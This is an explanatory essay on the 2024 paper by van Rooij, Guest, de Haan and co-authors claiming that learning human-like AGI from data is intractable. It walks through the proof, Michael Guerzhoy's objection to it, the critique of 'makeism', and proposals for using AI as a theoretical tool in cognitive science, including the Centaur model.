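# Ronald de Haan and co-authors on AGI hype, "makeism" and AI as a theoretical tool

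## What does the paper claim, and who wrote it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system with the domain-general abilities of a human mind. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others hope to build it with machine learning, in which a computer derives a program from examples instead of running one written by hand. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue that machine learning cannot produce AGI in practice, that the attempt is damaging the scientific study of the mind, and that AI is better used as a theoretical tool in that study.

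The practical claim depends on a mathematical result called the Ingenia Theorem. According to the authors, it shows that the work of learning a human-like program from samples of human behaviour grows so fast, as the situations become more complex, that no realistic amount of computing could finish it. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole capacity of a mind, such as language. Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed.

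The authors call the systems that companies build in the meantime "decoys", meaning that they look like minds but do not capture how human cognition works. A psychologist who studies a decoy to learn about people will misunderstand them. The authors think this is already happening, and point to researchers who treat language models as candidate models of human thought or propose using them in place of human participants in experiments.

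Their remedy is to bring back an older role for AI within cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, computer science, linguistics and neighbouring fields. In that role, AI supplies concepts, formal models, proofs and simulations that people use to build theories. They contrast this with "makeism", their name for the view that one can build cognition in a computer and explain it by doing so.

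These claims depend on one another less than the paper's order suggests. Even if the theorem failed, a machine that behaved like a person might work quite differently inside, and so be a bad guide to human thought. The case for using proofs and formal concepts in psychology hardly depends on the theorem.

### The six authors

Van Rooij is the lead author and a professor of computational cognitive science at Radboud University in Nijmegen, according to the Dutch technology outlet Computable (2024). Guest works in the same field at the same university. Federico Adolfi has a background in neuroscience and psychology and is affiliated with institutions in Frankfurt and Bristol. Antonina Kolokolova is a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland, and Patricia Rich is a philosopher at the University of Bayreuth.

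Ronald de Haan is an assistant professor at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC). The home page *Ronald de Haan* lists applying complexity theory to problems in AI as a main interest. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory any method needs to solve a given problem. De Haan specialises in parameterized complexity, the study of which features of a problem make it hard to solve, and wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject at the Technische Universität Wien in 2016.

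De Haan appears to have made no public statement on AGI apart from the joint paper. It is the only item on AGI in the University of Amsterdam's list of his publications, *Dr. R. (Ronald) de Haan*, which runs to 2025. Most of the others concern complexity and collective decisions, such as how to combine votes or judgments, divide goods fairly or spend a participatory budget. The closest he has come to discussing AGI on his own is an October 2019 lecture, "Using Computational Complexity in AI". In the abstract (ILLC, 2019), he described high computational demands as a significant obstacle to developing good AI systems. That concern is about making AI methods work better and does not address whether AGI is feasible. Van Rooij and Guest have made most of the public statements about the paper, and there is no evidence that De Haan shares every view they have expressed outside it.

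The collaboration predates the current argument about AGI. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, including de Haan and van Rooij, addressed a known difficulty in psychology. On the classical account of rationality, a person chooses the action with the highest expected utility, but no efficient method can do that for every situation. Three rival theories try to avoid this problem by proposing that the mind uses simple rules of thumb, specialised modules, or optimisation within limits on mental effort. All three rely on evolution to have equipped the mind with the right mechanisms. The group proved that evolution's task, as each theory describes it, is also intractable, so the theories only move the difficulty from the mind to evolution.

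A year later, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) published *How hard is cognitive science?*, the direct forerunner of the AGI paper. They imagined a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who has error-free records of what a person did in various situations and wants an explanation that fits them. They proved that no general procedure for finding one exists if explanations may be of any length. If length is limited, a procedure exists but takes impossibly long, even when the explanation need fit only half of the data. Dr. Conjectura can, however, quickly recognise a good explanation found by luck. The 2024 paper keeps much of this set-up but replaces the scientist with an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a working program.

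The group uses these results differently, though. Minds did evolve, so nobody could read the 2020 proof as showing that evolution failed, and the group read it as showing a gap in the three theories. In the AGI paper, they apply the same sort of proof to an engineering project and conclude that the project will fail. That conclusion needs more support, because such a proof applies to a problem as somebody has formalised it, and the real task may be different.

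Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2023) posted the first version on PsyArXiv, a server for psychology preprints, on 1 August 2023, and last edited it on 20 June 2024. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) had quoted its conclusion in an online note by 23 August 2023. The journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published the peer-reviewed version online on 27 September 2024 and in its issue of 1 December 2024. Most of the paper's evidence about actual AI systems therefore dates from 2023 or earlier.

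### Four ideas under one name

"AI" can refer to an idea, a kind of system, a field of research or a university department, and the authors think much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. They distinguish four ideas that "AI" can refer to. *AI-as-engineering* is the idea that intelligence can be recreated in artificial systems. *AI-as-psychology* is the idea that cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. *AI-as-ideology* is the idea that artificial systems can replace people, which the authors connect with sexist, racist and authoritarian aims. *AI-as-marketing* is the idea that the label "AI" helps sell technology and attract funding.

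A person can hold one of these ideas without the others. A psychologist might think of memory as computation without wanting to build an artificial one, and a company might sell its software as AI without caring how minds work. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who in 1983 gave the field two goals: getting computers to do smart things so that people don't have to, and using computers to simulate people to find out how they work. They complain that the engineering goal has crowded out the psychological one.

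For most of the paper, the authors use "AI-as-engineering" to mean only the project of creating AGI through machine learning. This excludes chess programs, decision support systems for doctors and factory robots, so the paper is not an attack on useful AI in general. The authors do extend the argument to single human capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because they think each of these already has to cope with an unlimited range of situations.

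Their idea of AGI is demanding too. A person can play chess, work out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later put the scene into a novel. A human-level system would likewise have to be able to apply any of its beliefs to any new problem. They usually write "human-like or human-level", but these are different standards. A machine might solve every problem that people can solve while behaving quite unlike them, and the Ingenia Theorem is about human-like behaviour.

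### Computable, tractable, NP-hard

Unlike critics who hold that machines cannot think because thinking is not computation, de Haan and his co-authors accept computationalism, the idea behind AI-as-psychology that cognition is computation. They therefore accept that some program generates human behaviour, but they deny that Dr. Ingenia could find it, or even a rough substitute, by learning from data.

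*Computational complexity for hype immunity* (van Rooij, 2026) defines an algorithm as a finite step-by-step procedure that turns any input into the required output when followed mindlessly. "Mindlessly" means that the procedure leaves no gaps for a person to fill, which is true of long multiplication but not of a recipe with the line "season to taste". A problem is *computable* if at least one algorithm solves it. Dr. Conjectura's search for explanations of unlimited length is uncomputable, because no algorithm solves it in general, however long it runs.

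*Tractability* is a stricter test than computability, because a computable problem may still be infeasible to solve in practice. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

Comparing every item in a list of *n* items with every other takes roughly *n*² steps. For 60 items, that is 3,600 steps, which a computer performing a billion steps a second finishes in about 4 microseconds. If each item is a switch that is either on or off, and the only method is to try every combination, the computer needs 2 to the power *n* steps. For 60 switches, that is a little over a billion billion steps, which would take the same computer about 36 years.

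| Input size *n* | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 | 4 microseconds | 36 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times quicker could handle only ten more switches in the same 36 years. For 500 observations, Rich and colleagues estimate about 10 to the power 150 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

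Sometimes, however, only a small part of the problem causes this explosion in running time. If only 10 of the 60 switches make the problem hard, a cleverer method might need about 61,000 steps (2¹⁰ × 60) and finish in 61 microseconds. Computer scientists call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* when the running time explodes only in one quantity and that quantity stays small. De Haan specializes in such problems. Guerzhoy's complaint about the data matters here because a problem that is intractable in general can become easy when its inputs have the right structure.

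The paper's proof of intractability relies on *NP-hardness*. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not a solution can be found that fast. Dr. Conjectura's search for an explanation of limited length is such a problem, since checking a candidate against the records is quick. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. NP includes thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which decades of effort have produced no such method. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but computer scientists generally assume so, and the step from "NP-hard" to "intractable" depends on that assumption.

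NP-hardness also applies to methods that must succeed on every input, so some inputs, perhaps many, can still be easy. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that learning may succeed for trivially simple situations, but argue that it cannot scale up to situations as complex as those people deal with every day.

### Possible in principle, feasible in practice

Two different computations are involved here. One is thinking, which brains do in seconds on limited energy. Van Rooij has long argued that whatever the brain computes must therefore be tractable. The theorem is consistent with this, since it holds even if every program under consideration runs quickly. The other computation is the search for such a program, starting from a record of what people do. This search can be very hard even when the program is short and fast.

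The paper's whole case against AGI depends on the difference between what is possible in principle and what is feasible in practice. Computationalism implies that a program for human cognition is possible in principle. De Haan and his co-authors say that many people in AI have gone on to assume that building one is feasible in practice, and then that it is inevitable and close. They accept the possibility in principle but reject the assumptions that followed. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who wrote in a 2005 reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." Fodor's remark is enough to show that feasibility does not follow from possibility, but they need the Ingenia Theorem to show that learning a human-like mind from data is infeasible.

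## Does the proof show that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

The Ingenia Theorem is about learning from data in general, and its proof works if the data may follow any pattern. Human behaviour follows particular patterns, though, and nobody has proved that those are hard to learn.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues call the problem AI-by-Learning. In it, Dr. Ingenia collects pairs of a situation *s* and a behaviour *b* that a person displayed in that situation. Each situation is written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, and each behaviour as another such string of some fixed length. The number *n* measures how complex the situations are. At *n* = 10,000, a situation holds as much information as about 1,250 characters of plain text, and there are roughly 10 to the power 3,010 possible situations.

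The pairs come from a probability distribution, *D*, which determines how often each situation arises and what people do in it. Dr. Ingenia can only draw samples from *D*. The task is to turn those samples into a program, *A*, that takes a situation and returns a human-like behaviour. The program may be no longer than *K*, which represents the available computer memory. It must also come from a class of programs rich enough to include simple neural networks, logic circuits or their equivalent. The authors think a mind needs more than that, but the proof does not require a richer class.

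People may respond to a situation in several ways, so the authors write *B*ₛ for the set of behaviours that count as human-like in situation *s*, and *B* for the set of all possible behaviours. A program that picked at random would be right with probability |*B*ₛ| / |*B*|. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do slightly better:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here ε(*n*) is the margin over chance. It must be "non-negligible", which means that as *n* grows it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(*n*), which may be just as small.

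This is a very weak requirement. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is appropriate, guessing is right half the time. With *n* = 10,000 and a margin of 1/*n*², the program only needs to be right 50.000001% of the time. If δ(*n*) is 1/*n*, one attempt in 10,000 has to produce such a program.

The authors make the task easier in other ways too:

- Dr. Ingenia can sample human behaviour randomly and without bias.
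- The data contain no errors, noise or irrelevant details.
- Any method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that meets the standard is guaranteed to exist.

In practice, engineers mostly train models on text and images scraped from the internet, often without knowing who produced an item or in what situation. De Haan and co-authors reason that if the task is infeasible under ideal conditions, it must be at least as hard under real ones.

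### How the proof works

Computer scientists often prove that a problem is hard by showing that a fast method for solving it would also solve another problem they already know is hard. They call this a *reduction*. The known hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, which, as the authors point out, has no special connection to human cognition.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, somebody supplies samples of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. They also supply a size limit *k* and promise that one of two cases holds:

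- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size *k* or less predicts *y* from *x* every time.
- **Chance:** no program of size *k* or less, however slow, predicts *y* noticeably better than a coin toss.

"Noticeably" has an exact meaning. In the chance case, a program may beat one half by at most 1 divided by 2 to the power *n*ᶜ, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. For *n* = 10,000 and *c* = ½, this limit is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

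It is hard to tell which case holds, even though the two are very different, because data can look like coin tosses and still come from a short program, much as an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is hard.

Now suppose that somebody had a fast method, *M*, for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

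1. Run *M* on the samples with *K* set to *k*, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human behaviour in it.
2. Test the program that *M* returns on fresh samples, and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times, because *M* may succeed only occasionally, and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program beats chance by a non-negligible margin, and "chance" if it does not.

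In the perfect case, a good program exists, so at least one run of *M* will almost certainly find a program that beats chance. In the chance case, no such program exists. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability.

It also counts as fast by the standards of complexity theory. Detecting a margin of 1/*n*² takes on the order of *n*⁴ test samples. For *n* = 10,000 that is 10 million billion, far too many to be practical, but *n*⁴ is still polynomial growth. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, so if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, neither does AI-by-Learning.

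The proof relies on the assumption that no fast randomised method can solve NP-hard problems, written NP ⊄ BPP. This is slightly stronger than the usual assumption, P ≠ NP, which rules out only fast non-random methods. The stronger assumption is necessary because the procedure draws random samples and can occasionally be wrong. Both assumptions are unproved but widely believed.

The proof needs the size limit because, in the chance case, no program of size *k* or less beats chance, but a longer one might. If *M* returned such a program, the procedure would give the wrong answer. The theorem is therefore about finding a program within a given size limit, including limits barely large enough for one. The task may be easier for an engineer who can use a program much longer than necessary.

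### What the authors infer from it

The theorem itself is a statement about a formal problem. The authors draw three further conclusions about actual AI.

They argue that AGI is not inevitable. In their view, anyone who claims that a search is bound to succeed in practice must have a feasible procedure that provably finds the target if it exists, and the theorem rules out such a procedure. This is a fair reply to people who call AGI inevitable, but it has less force against people who only think AGI is likely, because a forecast does not need a guaranteed procedure. The reply also hardly depends on the theorem, since people who call something inevitable should be able to say why.

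They also conclude that every existing AI system fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They argue that engineers produced these systems either with feasible procedures or by stopping an infeasible one early, so none of the systems can be a solution to AI-by-Learning. They infer that the systems, however impressive they seem, do not meet even the barely-better-than-chance standard and are wrong in exponentially many situations.

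The proof does not rule out learning human-level AI from data, because an NP-hard problem can have easy cases, and human behaviour could be one of them. The theorem also does not give the value of *n* at which the difficulty starts. De Haan and his co-authors place it somewhere below the complexity of everyday life, but that is a judgement about the world, which the proof cannot establish.

A program can also be wrong in "exponentially many" situations and still be right almost always. At *n* = 10,000, a program that failed in one situation in a million would fail in about 10 to the power 3,004 situations. If all situations were equally likely, it would still be right 99.9999% of the time.

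De Haan and his co-authors add that experience supports their argument, because systems that seem human-like in casual tests turn out not to be in rigorous ones. They cite examples from speech recognition and language, along with work that traced some apparently sudden gains in ability to the researchers' choice of metric. These findings fit the theorem, but they would fit just as well if the systems were simply unfinished. The co-authors also tell anyone who finds an AI very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". If they would dismiss any such finding as the product of a weak test, it is hard to see what result could count against them.

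They also conclude that building a mind piece by piece would not help. If engineers could feasibly learn a separate model of each mental capacity and feasibly join the models together, they could feasibly model the whole mind, which would contradict the theorem. So either learning some of the models or joining them must be infeasible. The logic is valid, but it rests on the assumption that the theorem applies to human minds.

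### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy denies that it does. He argues that the letter *D* has two different meanings in the paper. He posted this objection as a preprint in November 2024, and *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published it in 2026.

When the authors introduce Dr. Ingenia, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, *D* is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. The switch occurs at the first step of the reduction, where *M* receives samples that have nothing to do with people. If *M* is a method for learning human behaviour, there is no reason to expect it to work on those samples. It might return a useless program even in the perfect case, and the procedure would then give the wrong answer. That failure would be consistent with Perfect-vs-Chance being hard, so the proof would not rule out *M*.

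The proof does hold if *M* has to work for any distribution. Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix states this requirement, describing a mechanism that learns "regardless of the distribution". But then AI-by-Learning is a misleading name, because the problem is to learn an arbitrary function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions cannot feasibly be learned that way.

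The objection also undermines the argument from ideal conditions. Clean data and a low bar make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's in some respects, but it is much harder in another, because Dr. Ingenia has to handle every possible distribution and a real engineer has to handle only one. The difficulty of the formal problem therefore doesn't show that the real problem is hard too.

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in it with "image recognition in ImageNet". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test programs that recognise objects. The situations are now photographs and the behaviours are labels, but the mathematics is the same. The proof would therefore show that learning to classify these photographs is infeasible. Yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reported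 in 2012 that they had trained a neural network to classify them.

A simpler substitution avoids the possible objection that photographs in a fixed collection have a fixed size, while the theorem concerns what happens as *n* grows. Suppose each situation is a black-and-white image of any size, and the correct behaviour is to report whether more than half of its pixels are white. A program only has to count pixels, and a learner can discover this from examples however large the images become. The proof would apply to this task too, because no step in it depends on the behaviours being human.

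Both substitutions fail because the proof concerns the worst case. It shows that no fast method succeeds on all distributions, which leaves open whether one succeeds on any particular distribution. A single distribution cannot be intractable in this sense if a suitable program for it exists, because some method simply prints that program without looking at the data. Nobody knows which method does this for human behaviour, but the authors grant that the program exists. A proof about people would have to cover a family of distributions that all count as human and include some hard ones.

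### Could the authors repair the proof?

Guerzhoy does not rule out a better proof but sees several barriers to one. The most basic is that a reduction needs a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and the paper describes it only in words. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure. Chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities that random dots lack. A proof must account for such structure, because it may be what makes learning possible.

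A learning method's *inductive bias* is the set of built-in tendencies that make it better at some kinds of data than at others. No Free Lunch theorems imply that no method is best across all possible problems, but a method can still be very good at a particular one. Convolutional neural networks, for instance, apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, which suits photographs because an edge or an ear may appear anywhere. Some other bias might suit human behaviour.

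The authors allow Dr. Ingenia to use any method, present or future, but this covers every possible bias only for the problem in the proof, where the method must handle all distributions and no bias can suit them all. If the method had to learn only human behaviour, the right bias could make an otherwise hopeless search feasible.

Another possible repair uses the fact that people can follow algorithms. The authors say that cognitive scientists generally assume a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. If so, human behaviour might contain functions that are too hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough, because people have limited working memory and write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps may find the task much easier. If the data leave the steps out, the problem can become unlearnable for a reason that has little to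 do with whether AGI is feasible. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key.

The low bar makes the theorem sound strong, but it also makes this repair, a version about actual people, harder to prove. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat chance only on average across all situations. It could guess whenever a person was running some obscure algorithm and still pass easily by doing well at ordinary conversation. To rule this out, the authors would have to show that nearly all human behaviour is hard to learn, not just a few difficult parts of it.

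Guerzhoy argues that the paper does not prove the result stated in its abstract, and he seems to be right. The authors do not appear to have published a reply. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible. He agrees with the authors that nobody has proved it inevitable, and accepts that engineers may never find the right inductive biases.

### The argument from evolution

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a workshop paper by Guerzhoy (2026), raises a different kind of objection. A physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that use human language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The unlikely event might not surprise us, since only creatures on a planet where it had happened could ask about it. Guerzhoy still finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP,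 a minority position among computer scientists.

A less dramatic answer follows from the objection to the theorem. Evolution had to produce minds only once, in one world, and success in a single easy case would not show that P = NP.

Evolution also had a different task from Dr. Ingenia's, because it had no samples of human behaviour to imitate and worked by keeping the variants that survived and reproduced. The theorem could therefore be true, even of human behaviour, and minds could still have evolved. Evolution is more of a problem for the paper's broader claim that the creation of minds cannot be automated, because it created minds without any understanding, although it needed a planet and billions of years.

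Minds did evolve, so the group's 2020 proof about evolution implied that the theories were at fault. No comparable fact shows that the description of Dr. Ingenia's task is at fault. But if engineers one day trained a system that behaved like a person, the theorem would still be true, and the obvious conclusion would be that they had solved a different problem from AI-by-Learning.

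## What is makeism, and what would AI as a theoretical tool look like?

Even if engineers did build a system that behaved like a person, psychologists would still have to find out whether it explained anything about people. De Haan and his co-authors think that many researchers take this for granted. This is makeism, which they break into three claims:

- (a) People can build cognition in a computer.
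- (b) Building it would be enough to explain it.
- (c) Nobody can explain it without building it.

According to van Rooij and colleagues, all makeists accept (b) and some also accept (c). They trace these ideas to the early years of AI. In 1957, Herbert Simon announced that machines now existed that "think, that learn and create", and predicted that they would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman wrote in 1963 that people could program a computer to carry out any human thought process that science had explained. In 1977, Wendy Lehnert argued that experiments could hardly show how people answer even a question like "What's your name?", but that researchers could write a program that answered questions and learn from where it broke down.

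Of these, only Lehnert comes close to claiming that building something is a way to explain it, and the authors admit that they may be misreading her. For Feigenbaum and Feldman, the explanation comes before the program. Their view is closer to (c), because if people can program whatever they understand, they do not yet understand what they cannot program.

The authors think the early attempt to understand the mind through AI faded because of makeism. In their view, researchers became discouraged because they had set themselves an infeasible task. But slow computers with tiny memories would explain the disappointment just as well.

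### Why building a mind might not explain it

The authors reject makeism mainly because they think (a) is false, and they rely on the Ingenia Theorem to show this. Guerzhoy's objection therefore weakens this part of their case. But even a sound theorem would only make (b) useless, not refute it, because (b) only concerns what would follow if somebody succeeded.

A better argument against (b) starts from *multiple realisability*, which means that different methods and different physical systems can carry out the same computation. This argument does not need the theorem. The authors illustrate it with sorting. Suppose somebody receives cards in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 and hands them back as 1, 2, 3, 4. They may have used bubble sort, which goes through the cards swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order. After one pass, the cards read 3, 2, 1, 4. Or they may have used insertion sort,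 which takes each card in turn and slots it into place among the earlier ones. The cards then go from 3, 4, 2, 1 to 2, 3, 4, 1 to 1, 2, 3, 4.

An observer who sees only the start and the finish cannot tell which method the person used. Each method could also run in a brain, an electronic computer, a system of water pipes or a group of people following instructions. Ten methods and ten physical forms would give 100 theories that all fit the same behaviour.

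Even the task a system is performing can be uncertain. If it turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 4, it may be doubling numbers or computing powers of two. The difference appears only at 3, where doubling gives 6 and the power of two is 8. Philosophers use the term *underdetermination* for this problem, in which the data fit more than one theory.

A machine that behaved exactly like a person would therefore be only one candidate explanation of how people work, so even a system that passed every behavioural test could be a decoy in this sense. The authors usually mean something stronger, that today's systems do not match human behaviour even roughly. That claim needs support from either the theorem or evidence from tests.

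Observers can narrow down the candidates with other kinds of data. For 1,000 shuffled cards, bubble sort and insertion sort need hundreds of thousands of comparisons, while merge sort needs about 10,000, so timing would distinguish it from the other two. Psychologists use response times and errors in a similar way. Some underdetermination always remains, but the authors acknowledge that it affects their own theories too.

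### Porcelain and mainframes

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) extend the argument to "reverse engineering", a popular description of cognitive science as working out how the mind was put together. They compare two historical cases of actual reverse engineering.

European potters spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain with materials such as glass, soapstone and animal bones. Potters in Florence made a soft version by about 1575, but the alchemist Johann Böttger didn't make true porcelain until 1708, in Saxony. A potter can test a copy by comparing its properties with those of the original. Each match, such as in whiteness or translucence, is further evidence that the two are the same material.

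In 1967 the Soviet Union and its allies began copying the System/360, a family of mainframe computers that IBM had been selling since 1965. They had produced the first machine by 1971, with help from espionage and legally obtained licences. The copies could run IBM's software, which was the whole purpose, but some were quite different inside. One model, the ES-1040, combined features not found together in any single IBM machine. Comparing the parts would therefore have been a poor way to judge whether a copy worked.

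Guest and her co-authors argue that anyone who thinks the mind is a computer should reason as the Soviet engineers did. Instead, many researchers judge a neural network by how well its internal activity correlates with brain recordings, as if they were checking porcelain. Guest and her colleagues call such correlations "utterly misleading" for anyone who holds that view of the mind.

That goes too far. The Soviet engineers only needed a machine that would run the software, but a psychologist wants to know how one particular machine, the brain, works. Two computers running the same algorithm go through corresponding steps, so similar internal activity is evidence of a shared method, but it is weak evidence because systems responding to the same pictures may have correlated activity even if they process the pictures differently.

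### The case for building models

Some defenders of building treat it as a test of an explanation. Guest and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1995 of proving, "through building, that you have figured out how the human mechanism works". They also quote the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who argued in 2013 that replicating a mechanism in a different medium is the only way to be sure we understand it. This is a version of (c), and it has some force. For example, a theory of memory may seem complete until a programmer finds that it leaves open what happens when two memories conflict.

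Guest and colleagues reply that, by this standard, nobody could ever understand the mind, because nobody can feasibly build one. This reply again depends on the Ingenia Theorem. Another possible objection is that astronomers understand a good deal about stars without making any, although they do simulate them. If simulating counts as building, the two sides disagree less, because the critics of makeism also approve of simulations.

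The case for models that perform human tasks is stronger. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue that such models constrain theories more than abstract ones do, especially in realistic settings. They cite van Rooij's earlier work for the point that abstract theories can be intractable on real problems. They also respond to the problem of multiple realisability by arguing that fewer methods can do all the tasks as the tasks become more varied and demanding.

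One of their examples is about how people learn which response to make to each of several objects. With only two or three objects, learning from rewards can look the same as simple association combined with working memory. With a few more, the two theories predict different behaviour, so a slightly harder experiment can tell them apart.

Another example concerns the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain best known for its role in memory. Researchers disagreed about whether people need it to spot the odd one out in a set of complex pictures. Tyler Bonnen and co-workers ran the pictures from earlier experiments through a vision network. People needed the medial temporal lobe only when the network's output was not enough to identify the odd one out. Earlier researchers had called quite different sets of pictures "complex". The engineered network helped to resolve the dispute without anyone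 having to believe that the network was a mind.

Another advantage, according to the psychologist Galit Yovel, is that researchers can choose all of a network's training data, whereas they cannot control every face a child sees. In *How AI can advance psychological science*, Yovel (2025) reports that networks trained to recognise faces show some of the same peculiarities as people, while networks trained only on objects do not. She takes this to support the view that face recognition needs specialised machinery.

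Carvalho and Lampinen cite a study in which a general vision network, trained on both faces and objects, developed this specialisation on its own. These findings are compatible, but they do not settle whether people inherit the specialisation or acquire it through experience. Yovel leaves open whether a network's training corresponds only to a child's development or also to evolution. Researchers can use the networks to find possible causes of the effect, but they need evidence from people to identify the actual one.

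A common complaint is that such research replaces one black box with another. Yovel answers that psychologists have spent a century studying a black box and can apply the same skills to networks. They can also delete parts of a network or retrain it on different data, which they cannot do to a person. This makes networks easier to understand than brains but does not show that the two work alike.

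### Centaur as a test case

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the record of the session so far.

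Binz and colleagues then tested it on participants whose data they had left out of training. It beat specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. On average (geometric mean), it gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a participant actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues responded with *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). They found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven. Bowers is not a wholly independent critic, since he had earlier criticized neural networks with Adolfi, who co-wrote the AGI paper. Still, the limit on short-term memory is among the best-known facts about human thought, and a model of the mind should reproduce it. Anyone who had used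 Centaur in place of human participants in that test would have greatly overestimated people's short-term memory.

Carvalho and Lampinen also exclude black-box networks trained to reproduce experimental data. They want models that express a theory, though they think such networks may help researchers design experiments.

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds, as theories or as a way to automate science. An earlier preprint of theirs, *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists*, objects to handing over programming and writing as well. Not everyone in the field is so wary. Judith Fan of Stanford University, writing in the same journal issue as the 2026 article, presents generative AI as a powerful tool for studying how people create pictures, stories and music, according to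 the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*

Guest compares AI models with tide tables in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. People could predict the tides from tables long before they could explain them, and nobody thinks the tables explain the tides. The comparison suits Centaur quite well, although Centaur can handle new tasks, while a tide table is only useful for the place it was made for.

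But a good predictor can still help people who are looking for an explanation. In one decision task, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple, readable strategy did not. Centaur did not explain those choices, but its success in predicting them indicated that the strategy could be improved. The researchers then revised the strategy until it predicted about as well as Centaur.

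### Theories as formal problems

As an alternative, de Haan and his co-authors propose first describing a mental capacity, such as reasoning or drawing analogies, as a formal problem with defined inputs and outputs. This follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves from the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that run it. Theorists can study the problem without knowing the algorithm or the parts.

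Theorists can then ask whether the problem is tractable, as anything the brain computes must be. If it is not, they look for the smallest change that makes the theory tractable and keeps its main idea. If there is no such change, they may need to start again.

Structure mapping, a theory of analogy by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, shows how this works. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they match the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets, because in both cases the larger object attracts the smaller ones, which revolve around it. They rely on these relations and ignore the sun's heat and color. As a formal problem, the input is two descriptions, each listing objects and the relations between them. The output is the pairing of objects that preserves the largest connected set of relations.

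Finding the best pairing is NP-hard, so the theory cannot be right for every possible input. Van Rooij and other colleagues analysed the sources of this difficulty in 2008, one of which is the number of objects. With five objects in each description, there are only 120 ways to pair them all off, and checking which relations match is quick for each. With 20 objects, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways.

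The theory becomes tractable if people use structure mapping only when few objects are involved, or simplify the situation first. This revised theory predicts that adding objects should soon make an analogy much harder to find, while adding relations between the same objects should make it only a little harder. If experiments showed that people easily handle many objects at once without simplifying, theorists would have to look for a different restriction.

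If the authors treated AI-by-Learning like structure mapping, they would ask which features of human behaviour make it easier to learn, which is much the same question as Guerzhoy's.

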